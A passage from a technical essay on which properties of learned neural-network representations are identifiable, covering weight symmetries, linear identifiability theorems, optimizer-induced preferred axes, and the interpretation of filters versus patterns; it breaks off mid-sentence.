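Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out how much freedom such a function σ leaves. They look for every invertible A that has a matching matrix B with σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z. For ReLU, A must be a reordering of the neurons combined with a positive rescaling of each one, and B is equal to A. If b₁ is the constant vector that the first layer adds, the weights change as follows:

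W₁ → AW₁, b₁ → Ab₁, W₂ → W₂A⁻¹.

Positive rescaling works because doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, which the next layer can halve. Mixing coordinates fails because ReLU discards information, turning both (3, −1) and (3, −2) into (3, 0). If we take the sum and difference of the coordinates before applying ReLU, the same vectors become (2, 4) and (1, 5), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No matrix B applied after ReLU can turn (3, 0) into both of them.

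Other activation functions allow slightly different changes. Squaring allows reordering and any nonzero rescaling, because the next layer can divide by the square of the factor. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, allows only reordering if the next layer can compensate only with a matrix. If that layer also has an adjustable constant, we can reverse the sign of a neuron's input too, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).

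The ReLU result shows that individual neurons are more fully determined than query coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the matrices allowed by ReLU are exactly those that map the set of positive coordinate half-lines to itself. Networks related by these matrices therefore have the same neurons, apart from order and scale. A penalty on the squared weights also fixes the scale, as it did for the item embeddings in a recommender system.

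Godfrey and colleagues checked the prediction on a five-layer image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the inputs to one layer's ReLU functions, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

The derivation requires the outputs to agree for every possible input. Requiring them to agree only on a particular data set can leave more freedom. If two neurons receive positive inputs for every image in the data, ReLU leaves those inputs unchanged, and we can mix them by any invertible G that keeps them positive.

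### Normalization and the residual stream

A transformer carries one vector per position from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Each layer reads a normalized copy of this vector and adds its result back to the original. Root-mean-square normalization divides the vector x by

r(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain.

A rotation Q doesn't change the length of x, so r(Qx) = r(x). Without the gains, normalizing Qx therefore gives the same result as normalizing x and then applying Q. The gains break this equality because they scale different coordinates by different amounts. But the next matrix W multiplies the normalized vector, so we can replace W with W·diag(g), where g lists the gains, and set every gain to 1. The network's output stays the same, and the normalization now commutes with rotations.

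Stretching one coordinate doesn't pass through the normalization, because its effect on r depends on the input. Doubling the first coordinate doubles r for the vector (1, 0) but leaves it unchanged for (0, 1). Without normalization, any invertible map of the residual stream would be possible. Normalization narrows this to rotations and reflections, plus a rescaling of the whole stream if we ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Layer normalization, an older variant, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it allows only the rotations and reflections that keep the line through (1, 1, …, 1) in place.

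*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes the full change to the network. The embedding matrix E turns words into vectors, and the output matrix U turns the final vector into scores for the next word. Rotating the residual stream means making four replacements:

E → QE, W_read → W_read Qᵀ, W_write → QW_write, U → UQᵀ.

Here W_read stands for every matrix that takes its input from the stream and W_write for every matrix that adds to it. Every layer must use the same Q, because each layer adds a result h to x, and the sum becomes Q(x + h) only if Q rotates both terms. The network therefore has one free rotation rather than one per layer. In a stream with 512 coordinates, this rotation has 130,816 free parameters.

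| Part of the network | Change of weights | Matrices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive linear maps | W₁ → GW₁, W₂ → W₂G⁻¹ | any invertible G |
| Queries and keys | W_Q → GW_Q, W_K → G⁻ᵀW_K | any invertible G |
| Queries and keys with rotary encodings | the same | a rotation and rescaling of each coordinate pair |
| Values and output of a head | W_V → GW_V, W_O → W_O G⁻¹ | any invertible G |
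| ReLU layer | W₁ → AW₁, b₁ → Ab₁, W₂ → W₂A⁻¹ | reordering and positive rescaling |
| Residual stream with root-mean-square normalization | the four replacements above, with gains set to 1 | one rotation or reflection for all layers |

### The output layer

These symmetries set a lower bound on the freedom. Two networks that compute the same function could also differ in other ways, such as by a nonlinear map between their representations, but a theorem rules this out for the last layer.

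A language model gives each token y (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next after a text x:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)).

The sum runs over all tokens y′. The vector f(x) is the last-layer representation of the text, with M coordinates, and g(y) is the output vector of the token. The probabilities depend only on the inner products of these vectors, so replacing f by Af and g by A⁻ᵀg leaves every probability unchanged. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models give the same probabilities, their last-layer representations must be related by an invertible linear map.

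To see why, suppose that a second model f′, g′ gives the same probabilities. For any two tokens a and b, take the logarithm of p(a | x)/p(b | x). The denominators cancel, which leaves

(g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x).

We can choose M pairs of tokens and write their difference vectors as the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations for these pairs combine into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every text, however complicated the networks that compute f and f′.

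The proof assumes a diversity condition, which is that there are M pairs of outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model with 768 coordinates and 50,000 tokens easily meets this minimum. A classifier with 512 coordinates and ten classes fails the condition, because ten output vectors have at most nine independent differences. Its predictions determine only nine weighted sums of the representation and leave the other 503 dimensions unconstrained.

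Even when the condition holds, the theorem does not determine the lengths of the vectors f(x) or the angles between them. The cosine similarity of two texts can therefore change while the predictions stay the same, as it did for items in a recommender system.

The same formula describes many classifiers, the language model BERT, and methods that learn to pick an input's true match from a set of distractors. Roeder and colleagues trained one such method on small images and found that the representations from separate runs became more linearly related with more training, more data and larger networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a score based on canonical correlations. The last layers were much more strongly related across models than three earlier layers were. The four models have different widths, so no invertible matrix can relate their full representations,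 but we would expect this pattern if the output formula constrains the last layer most directly.

The theorem also assumes that the two models give exactly the same probabilities, which *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* notes is rare in practice. Nelson and colleagues show that perfect training on unlimited data would make these probabilities equal if the model class is rich enough and every token has some chance of coming next. Real training falls short of this, and nearly equal probabilities may not be enough. Nelson and colleagues cite a result that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two language models' predictions can be small while their last-layer representations differ substantially.

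### Intermediate layers

Activations in earlier layers pass through nonlinear operations before they reach the output, so the inner-product argument doesn't apply to them. Nelson and colleagues prove a result for these layers by adding an assumption about distances.

The theorem splits the network into an encoder f, which computes the representation of interest, and a remainder g, which turns it into the output. The remainder must be locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L, meaning that the distance between the outputs of any two nearby representations is between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L times the distance between the representations themselves. If L = 0, the remainder preserves these distances exactly. The remainder must also be smooth and give different representations different outputs, and the representations must fill a convex region, one without holes or dents.

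Suppose that all optimal networks have the same outputs. Then any two optimal encoders agree up to a rigid map (a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift), with an error of at most

ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ.

Here Δ is the largest distance between two representations and c_D is a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions D.

The proof connects the two encoders through the output their networks share. If g and g′ are the two remainders, g′⁻¹∘g takes each representation in the first network to the corresponding one in the second. Both g and g′⁻¹ change distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so their composition changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)². By a theorem from geometry, a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid map, which preserves them exactly.

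The distance condition rules out most ways to mix linear layers. In the one-weight autoencoder, for example, the decoder in the solution (10, 0.1) shrinks distances tenfold, so L would have to be at least 9. The condition therefore acts much like a penalty on the weights and allows the same rotations.

The numerical bound is too loose to be useful. Nelson and colleagues give c₃ ≈ 18.8 for three dimensions. If L = 0.01, so the remainder changes distances by at most about 1%, the error bound is 2.7 times the largest distance in the representation. It drops below that distance only when L is less than about 0.0014. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in real networks, and argue that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

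An experiment on handwritten digits supports the general relationship, but not the size of the bound. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders that compress each image to two numbers. They used orthogonal weight matrices and a version of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by α instead of setting them to zero, so the decoder's constant is at most 1/α³. As α approached 1 and the decoder came closer to preserving distances, the error after the best rigid alignment of each pair fell towards zero.

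Their extension to the intermediate layers of language models has a gap because it treats the last-layer representation as the output, and that representation is unique only up to an invertible linear map. Suppose the layers in between do nothing, so that L = 0. The theorem would then imply that the intermediate representation is unique up to a rigid map, yet it is identical to the last-layer representation, which we can stretch freely. Using the log-probabilities as the output would close the gap, but the distance condition would then have to hold for the output vectors as well.

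### Choosing axes with independent component analysis

Whitening a trained network's representations and then applying ICA can remove much of the remaining freedom. If two representations agree up to an invertible linear map, they differ only by a rotation or reflection after whitening, so ICA should find matching axes in both.

Nelson and colleagues prove that if two runs agree up to a linear map with error ε, then after whitening and ICA they agree up to order and sign with an error of at most Kε + K′ε². The constants grow when the ICA score has a flat maximum, because a small disturbance can then move the best rotation a long way. The theorem assumes that this maximum is unique apart from order and sign, which rules out Gaussian representations, but it doesn't assume that the data come from independent sources. It therefore guarantees that the axes are consistent across runs, but not that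 they correspond to real causes.

For autoencoders, another theorem addresses when the true hidden factors can be recovered. It requires perfect reconstruction, independent non-Gaussian factors, and a mapping from factors to data that nearly preserves distances. On four data sets of rendered or photographed scenes with known factors, adding ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score for keeping factors in separate coordinates from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods.

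Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large network trained on microscope images of cells. They trained decision trees on the network's features to detect whether a particular gene had been disrupted, and tested them on plates of cells the trees had not seen. For the gene EIF3H, the score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.724 after whitening alone, 0.725 after whitening and a random rotation, and 0.749 after whitening and ICA. All three versions of the features contain the same information. ICA probably helped because decision trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when a single coordinate carries the relevant signal.

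### How closely trained networks agree

Nelson and colleagues measured how well different kinds of map align four pairs of trained networks. Two of the pairs are separate runs of the same model: Pythia-160M, a small public language model, and ResNet-18, an image classifier. The other two pairs are masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. One pair is two versions of the same general image model, called "timm" and "original", and the other is a small and a base-sized model named after CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset.

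The table gives the average distance that remains between matching representations after alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

| Pair of models | Order and sign | Rigid map | Linear map | ICA, then order and sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoder, timm and original | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
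| CheXpert, small and base | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The rigid maps in this table are also allowed to rescale the whole representation. The Pythia and ResNet-18 measurements come from the layer just before the output, so they test the theorem of Roeder and colleagues rather than the one for intermediate layers.

In every pair, matching individual coordinates leaves a much larger error than a rigid map does, so the coordinates of one run are not just a reordering of the other's. This holds even for ResNet-18, whose last representation comes from ReLU neurons. The ReLU symmetry applies to networks that compute exactly the same function by the same steps, but two training runs can reach similar predictions through different neurons.

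The comparison between rigid and linear maps fits the theory less well. The theory predicts that masked autoencoders agree up to a nearly rigid map and that language models may need a general linear one. But replacing the rigid map with a general linear one reduces the error by 67% for the first pair of masked autoencoders and by only 13% for Pythia. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since the first allows an error of unknown size and the second permits linear differences without requiring them. The 67% reduction does suggest that the two masked autoencoders differ by considerable stretching.

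Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of Pythia as excellent, but an error of 0.131 is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the error from always predicting the average representation. A few extreme representations could also inflate the largest distance and make all the errors look small. The errors are also measured on the same data used to fit the maps, which favours the more flexible maps. For Pythia's 768 coordinates, a linear map has 589,824 parameters and a rotation has 294,528.

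ICA closes between 25% (for Pythia) and 59% (for the first pair of masked autoencoders) of the gap between matching coordinates and the best rigid map. It uses information about how the two networks correspond only at the end, to match the order and sign of the components.

### Preferred axes after training

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that the coordinates of a trained transformer's residual stream are more meaningful than other sets of perpendicular directions, even though the stream's symmetry implies they should not be. One sign is the outlier dimension, a coordinate with values far larger than the rest. A random rotation would hide it, turning a value of 100 in one of 512 coordinates into values of about 4 spread over all of them.

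The architecture's symmetry can't explain the effect, so it must come from how the network is trained or run. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* rules out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributes the effect to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Small language models trained with plain gradient descent don't develop the preferred axes, which supports this explanation.

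Adam's steps depend on the choice of axes because Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, this makes every weight move by the same amount, up or down. For a descent direction of (12, 4), Adam's first step is therefore proportional to (1, 1). The rotation used earlier turns (12, 4) into (10.4, −7.2), for which Adam's step is proportional to (1, −1). But rotating the original step (1, 1) gives (1.4, −0.2), so the resulting weights depend on whether the rotation comes before or after the step. The order makes no difference for plain gradient descent, because its step is proportional to the gradient and rotates with it.

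*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured the consequence by training from the same starting point in different hidden coordinates. With Adam, a general rotation changed the fitted matrix by about a third of its size, while reordering the coordinates and reversing their signs changed it only by rounding error. With gradient descent, no rotation changed the matrix beyond rounding error. Across twelve problems, training with Adam in rotated coordinates was not systematically better or worse at recovering the target. The random starting weights had no preferred direction, so no set of axes could be best for Adam on average.

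The starting weights can introduce preferred axes. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) points out that when each weight is drawn uniformly from an interval, the possible weight vectors fill a cube, which looks different after a rotation.

Adam also seems to benefit from the usual coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) rotated the weights of a 124-million-parameter language model during training and found that Adam performed worse, especially when the rotation mixed weights across the whole network rather than within single layers. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found the same for a GPT-2 model of similar size. Most of these rotations are not symmetries of the network, so the experiments show how well Adam trains in different coordinates, not whether individual coordinates of the residual stream carry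 meaning.

Adam's results also depend on the coordinates of the data. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) trained linear classifiers on slightly rotated versions of one data distribution. At almost every angle, Adam-type optimizers ended further from the best possible boundary than gradient descent did. A filter learned with Adam may therefore depend on the coordinates used to store the inputs, even if the objective does not.

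Different training runs can have different preferred axes. Adam treats all coordinates alike, so chance can decide which become outliers. If training aligned the whole representation with the axes, two runs would differ mainly in the order and signs of their coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, compared nine runs of Pythia-70m, whose residual stream has 512 coordinates, and found no sign of this. The best rotations between runs were about as far from the nearest reordering as random rotations would be. Part of this randomness may come from the method, because noise determines the fitted rotation in directions where the residual stream hardly varies.

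## What can be read from an individual filter

Suppose a bank returns two features, z₁ and z₂, and the label y equals z₁. A researcher could report that the features predict y perfectly, that one feature is enough, and that z₁ matters more than z₂. Mixing the features gives u₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u₂ = z₁ − z₂. Since y = (u₁ + u₂)/2, the prediction is still perfect, but it needs both new features and weights them equally. If the objective allows this mixing, perfect prediction is a fact about the data, but the other two claims hold only for the bank that the program happened to return.

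The same check sorts other common claims.

| Claim | Any invertible map | Rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|
| the span of the filters, and any pixel that every filter ignores | stays the same | stays the same |
| the best accuracy that any decoder can reach | stays the same | stays the same |
| the intrinsic dimension of the features | stays the same | stays the same |
| the distances between images in feature space | can change | stays the same |
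| the angle between two filters | can change | stays the same if the filters are orthonormal |
| the weights of one filter, and so its picture | can change | can change |
| how few features a prediction needs | can change | can change |
| the ranking of features by variance or importance | can change | can change |

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve or surface where the features lie. For example, as an object turns on a table, the features of its image trace a curve, which has dimension 1 however many features there are. An invertible linear map can stretch or tilt the curve but can't change its dimension.

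Claims in the lower rows may still be right, but they need support from something other than the objective, such as a realistic noise model or the independence assumption of ICA.

### Sparsity, additivity and intrinsic dimension

These distinctions affect a practical estimate in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025). Suppose a statistician wants to learn from hospital records whether a treatment works. Sicker patients may be more likely to receive it and less likely to recover, which makes the treatment look worse than it is. If only an X-ray shows how sick a patient was, the statistician can run the X-ray through a pretrained network and adjust for the features it outputs. The network's next layer could undo any invertible mixing of these features, so Schulte and colleagues ask which assumptions about the features would remain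 true under every such mixing.

The adjustment needs some assumption because it requires learning how recovery depends on about a thousand features. Statisticians often assume that the dependence is sparse (only a few features matter) or additive (each feature contributes separately). Schulte and colleagues prove that almost every invertible map destroys both properties, apart from trivial cases such as an additive function that is linear. For example, y = z₁² depends on one feature. In terms of u₁ and u₂ it becomes (u₁² + 2u₁u₂ + u₂²)/4, which depends on both, and the product u₁u₂ can't be split into separate contributions. They also prove that every invertible map preserves the smoothness of the function and the intrinsic dimension of the features.

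Estimating a function takes far more data without additivity. For an additive function with two bounded derivatives, the worst-case error after n observations shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes about 6 times as much data. Without additivity, the exponent is −2/(4 + d), where d is the number of features. With 1,024 features, halving the error would take 2⁵¹⁴ times as much data. But Schulte and colleagues estimate that the features of their X-rays have an intrinsic dimension of only about 12, and using 12 for d reduces the factor to 256. This rate is still too slow for a reliable adjustment, so they also assume that the function depends on the features through a few smooth intermediate quantities. Mixing the features preserves this assumption too.

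They tested the argument on 50,000 film reviews, using 768 features from the language model BERT. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether the review was positive, so a plain comparison was badly biased. Then they adjusted for this with double machine learning, which fits one model to the outcome and another to the treatment. Ordinary linear regression, which is invariant to mixing, removed the bias. The lasso, which favours sparse weights, did not, and neither did a random forest, which splits the data on one feature at a time.

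The experiment matters because the theorem concerns randomly chosen maps, and a trained network might have preferred axes in which the dependence is sparse. The lasso's failure suggests that BERT's axes don't make the dependence sparse. But invariance wasn't sufficient, since a simpler method that models only the outcome stayed biased even with linear regression.

All these mixtures support the same predictions, so someone who only needs predictions and uses an invariant method to make them can ignore which mixture a program returned. The lasso is not invariant, and gives a different answer for a different mixture. The choice of mixture also matters to a researcher who publishes a picture of one filter, or a surgeon who relies on its weights, because their conclusions are about that filter and not the span.

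### A filter is not a picture of its signal

Even when the data determine a filter completely, its weights may not show which channels contain the signal. In the earlier two-channel recording, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the brain signal and n is the distractor. Only the filter (1, −1) recovers s exactly. Its weights on the two channels are equally large, yet x₂ contains none of the signal.

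Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the channels, from the signal's pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The pattern can be derived from the filter and the covariance of the data. Suppose all variables have mean zero, and write the data as

x = Az + ε,

where z = Fᵀx are the features, the columns of A are their patterns, and ε is whatever remains. We require ε to be uncorrelated with the features, so that Az contains everything in x that the features can explain linearly. Multiplying both sides by zᵀ and averaging over the data removes ε and leaves E[xzᵀ] = AΣ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Since zᵀ = xᵀF, the left side is also equal to E[xxᵀ]F = ΦF, where Φ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Therefore

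A = ΦFΣ⁻¹.

The pattern for a single filter f is Φf divided by the variance of the feature. If s has variance 1 and n has variance 4, Φ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). For f = (1, −1), Φf = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The feature has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel alone.

A channel that carries no class information on its own can even have the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues describe two classes with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and a shared covariance matrix with rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The second channel has the same distribution in both classes, yet the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2) because the second channel helps cancel the noise in the first. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0). Including the second channel raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 for the first channel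 alone to 0.92 for the classifier's output.

A filter has the same shape as its pattern if it is an eigenvector of Φ, as PCA filters are. Otherwise, their shapes differ. The filter shows which image of a given strength would produce the largest feature value. The pattern shows how the average image changes as the feature increases, if the relationship is linear.

How much a filter's weights can differ from the signal's pattern depends on the noise. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 recordings from an 8-by-8 grid of channels, with a weak signal and a strong distractor. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. This rose to 0.65 with a penalty that favours zero weights and to 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. Patterns computed from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. Computing the covariance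 of each channel with the class label did about as well.

They also analysed scalp recordings from a resting person, where theory predicts what a pattern from a single brain source should look like. Fitting a single source to each of five patterns gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the corresponding filters, for which such a fit makes no physical sense.

The zeros in a sparse filter don't show which channels lack the signal. The filter (1, −1) has no zeros, but the signal it recovers appears in only one channel. If both channels instead record only s, the sparse filter (1, 0) recovers it, although the pattern is (1, 1).

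*Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, a guide for researchers who record brain activity, advises converting such filters before interpreting them. It also warns against using the converted weights to predict new recordings, since they are not guaranteed to be suitable for prediction.

### What patterns leave unsettled

Patterns can be mixed just as filters can. Replacing F with FG changes the patterns from A to AG⁻ᵀ, which preserves their span but not the individual patterns.

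A pattern also depends on the other filters in the bank. Suppose we keep f₁ and replace f₂ by f₁ + f₂. The data can be written as

a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ = (a₁ − a₂)z₁ + a₂(z₁ + z₂).

The filter f₁ hasn't changed, but its pattern has gone from a₁ to a₁ − a₂, while the other filter has changed and its pattern is the same as before. Anyone who publishes the pattern of one filter should therefore say which other filters they used to compute it.

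A pattern can also mislead if the filter is imperfect. In the two-channel example, the filter (1, −0.5) gives s + 0.5n, which still contains some of the distractor. As a result, the filter's pattern is (1.5, 1), which wrongly suggests that the signal appears in the second channel. Haufe and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with correlated brain processes, where a channel can appear in the pattern because it records a different process that tends to be active at the same time. So a pattern would give the surgeon a better map than the weights do, but it wouldn't show which tissue produces the signal.

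Patterns have one clear advantage over filters when the units of the inputs change. If we store Bx instead of x for some invertible matrix B, each pattern a becomes Ba, and differences between class means are multiplied by B in the same way. We can therefore compare a pattern with a difference between class means in any units, but we can't do this with a filter.

### Are single units better than random directions?

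Researchers often try to interpret each unit of a neural network separately. They can test this practice by comparing the units with random mixtures of them.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that most strongly activated a given unit with those that had the largest values along a random direction in the same layer. They used images the networks had not trained on, and tested both networks trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. In both cases the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. One random direction, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that the units are no better than a random set of axes.

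They judged the images by eye and gave no numbers. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured the effect with a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. The test has these steps:

1. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations.
2. In every image, mark the area where the unit exceeds this level.
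3. Compare the marked area with the area labelled as a given concept, by dividing the overlap of the two areas by their union.
4. If this ratio is above 0.04 over the whole collection, count the unit as a detector of the concept. If several concepts qualify, keep the best match.
5. Count how many different concepts have at least one detector.

Bau and colleagues applied the test to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Then they multiplied the layer's output by a random 256-by-256 rotation and repeated the test on the rotated axes. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the further the axes turned, the fewer detectors they found. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could begin by reversing it.

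*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other networks and found a large drop in the number of detectors in both. It also tested whether a network could learn from rotated features. The original network classified 50.3% of images correctly. Retraining its top layers raised this to 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with rotated ones, so rotation had almost no effect on accuracy despite its large effect on the number of detectors.

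Zhou and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random mixture look as consistent as those for a unit, but the mixture matches the concept less well over the whole collection. A handful of top images is therefore weak evidence that an axis represents a concept.

The 80% drop shows that these units match labelled concepts much better than random axes do. Nobody searched for a better rotation, so these units may not be the best axes. The threshold of 0.04 is also low enough that a unit can pass when it overlaps only slightly with a concept, and the unit may respond to several other things.

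Units in this kind of layer may be special because ReLU acts on each of them separately and so allows only reordering and rescaling. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this explanation more directly, using activation functions that favour axes other than the individual neurons. After training, the activations clustered around the new axes. This suggests that the position of the axes depends partly on the designer's choice of function, not on the data alone. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes experiments that rotate a layer and retrain the later ones. It reaches a compatible conclusion, that the choice of axes matters but a network doesn't need one particular set to reach a given accuracy.

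### Small preferences in language models

The residual stream of a language model has no ReLU, so there is less reason to expect its coordinates to be special. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are, using 12 models from six families. They compared the coordinates with three kinds of target: the coordinates of other language models, the brain activity of people reading the same sentences, and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For each target, they found the single coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of examples, then measured the correlation on new examples. They repeated this after a random rotation and after a rotation trained to maximize the match.

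The model's own coordinates did slightly but consistently better than random rotations. When de Varda and colleagues matched the coordinates of Pythia-160M with those of the other models, the average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. For brain activity, it was 0.065 compared with 0.054 in one experiment, and 0.071 compared with 0.052 in another. For the linguistic properties, the average advantage ranged from 0.018 to 0.054. But the trained rotation did better than the model's own coordinates for every model and every target, usually by a much larger margin.

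The advantage comes mostly from training. In pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, it rose from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. An effect of this size may be too small to show up in a fitted rotation of the whole residual stream, which could explain why McCann found no sign of shared axes in Pythia-70m.

Network Dissection lacked a comparison with the best rotation. A language model's coordinates are slightly better than arbitrary axes, but a researcher who studies only single coordinates will miss most of what they could find in a well-chosen direction. De Varda and colleagues note that the coordinates of image networks and of sensory areas in the brain come much closer to the best rotation.

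### Why reproducible axes may still lack meaning

An axis can appear in every run without meaning anything, just as a straight line fitted to a curve can come out the same each time and still be wrong. De Varda and colleagues therefore treat the recurrence of an axis and its match to an interpretable property as separate claims.

Filters can recur across runs simply because the runs share an objective. The mixtures that weak feature noise selects recur for this reason. The classifier with weights (1, 2) is also unique up to scale, but its larger weight is on a channel that carries no information about the class.

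If an axis recurs across repeated runs, we can rule out chance as the reason, but the axis may still depend on something the runs share, such as the noise level, the activation function, the optimizer or the units of the data. To test one of these, we have to change it and train again. To find out what the axis represents, we need labelled concepts, measurements of the true sources or an intervention on the network.

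### Naming the axes of a neuron's subspace

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they describe what makes a visual neuron fire. In a typical experiment, they show an animal random flickering patterns and record when the neuron produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, model the firing rate as

r = N(k₁ᵀs, …, kₘᵀs),

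where s is the recent stimulus, k₁ to kₘ are the neuron's filters and N is an unknown nonlinear function. Because N can have any form, it can undo any invertible mixing of the filter outputs. The model therefore determines at most the subspace that the filters span.

The simplest way to estimate a filter is to average the stimuli that came just before a spike. If the neuron has one filter, this spike-triggered average recovers it, provided the stimuli have no preferred direction and N shifts the average. If the neuron has several filters, the average is a weighted sum of them and may not match any of them.

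Spike-triggered covariance finds further directions by computing the covariance matrix of the stimuli that preceded spikes and selecting eigenvectors along which the variance is higher or lower than for all stimuli. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix can always be chosen at right angles to each other, and programs return them that way, but the neuron's filters may be at any angle to each other.

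For example, suppose the stimulus has two independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and the neuron's firing rate is (k₁ᵀs)² + (k₂ᵀs)², with k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The spike-triggered average is zero, because s and −s are equally likely to cause a spike. The spike-triggered covariance has eigenvectors (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), with variances 2.6 and 1.4. These eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two filters, so neither points along k₁ or k₂.

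If u and v are the outputs of the two eigenvectors, the firing rate is also 1.6u² + 0.4v² for every stimulus. This description has two perpendicular filters of unequal strength, while the other has two equally strong filters 53° apart. Both predict the same spikes, so no recording of this neuron's responses could show which one matches its wiring.

To identify the axes, we need a further assumption about how the neuron combines its inputs. Suppose a different neuron fires whenever k₁ᵀs or k₂ᵀs exceeds a threshold. Its firing region then has two straight edges, each perpendicular to one of the filters, so we can identify both filters from the region's shape. The data can contradict this assumption, for instance if an edge is curved. Burge and Jaini's proposal to identify a neuron's inputs from a noise model relies on another assumption of this kind.

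Samengo and Gollisch (2012) explain in *Spike-triggered covariance* that the original method is guaranteed to find the right subspace only if the stimuli are Gaussian. Natural images are not, so the method may return misleading directions for them. Convention also affects how the filters look. Schwartz and colleagues remove the spike-triggered average from the stimuli before computing the covariance, because this makes the axes easier to display. Other groups combine the two steps differently and find the same subspace.

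The number of free parameters in an invertible linear mixing of filters grows as the square of the number of filters. Some neurons respond to as many as a dozen features, according to *Identifying functional bases for multidimensional neural computations* (2013). Mixing 12 filters involves 144 free parameters.

### Angles between concept directions

A language model's predictions don't determine the angles between concept directions. If every text vector f becomes Af and every token vector g becomes A⁻ᵀg, for an invertible matrix A, the predictions stay the same but the angles can change. Research on language models nevertheless often treats perpendicular concept directions as a sign that the concepts are unrelated.

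Let a concept direction be the difference between the output vectors of two tokens, such as "king" and "queen". Suppose two concept directions are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). Multiplying them by a matrix A⁻ᵀ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), which reduces the angle between them from 90° to 45°. The angle depends on a choice of coordinates that training may not determine, as do cosine similarities in a recommender system.

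Park, Choe and Veitch respond by changing the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. In place of d₁ᵀd₂ they use

d₁ᵀC⁻¹d₂,

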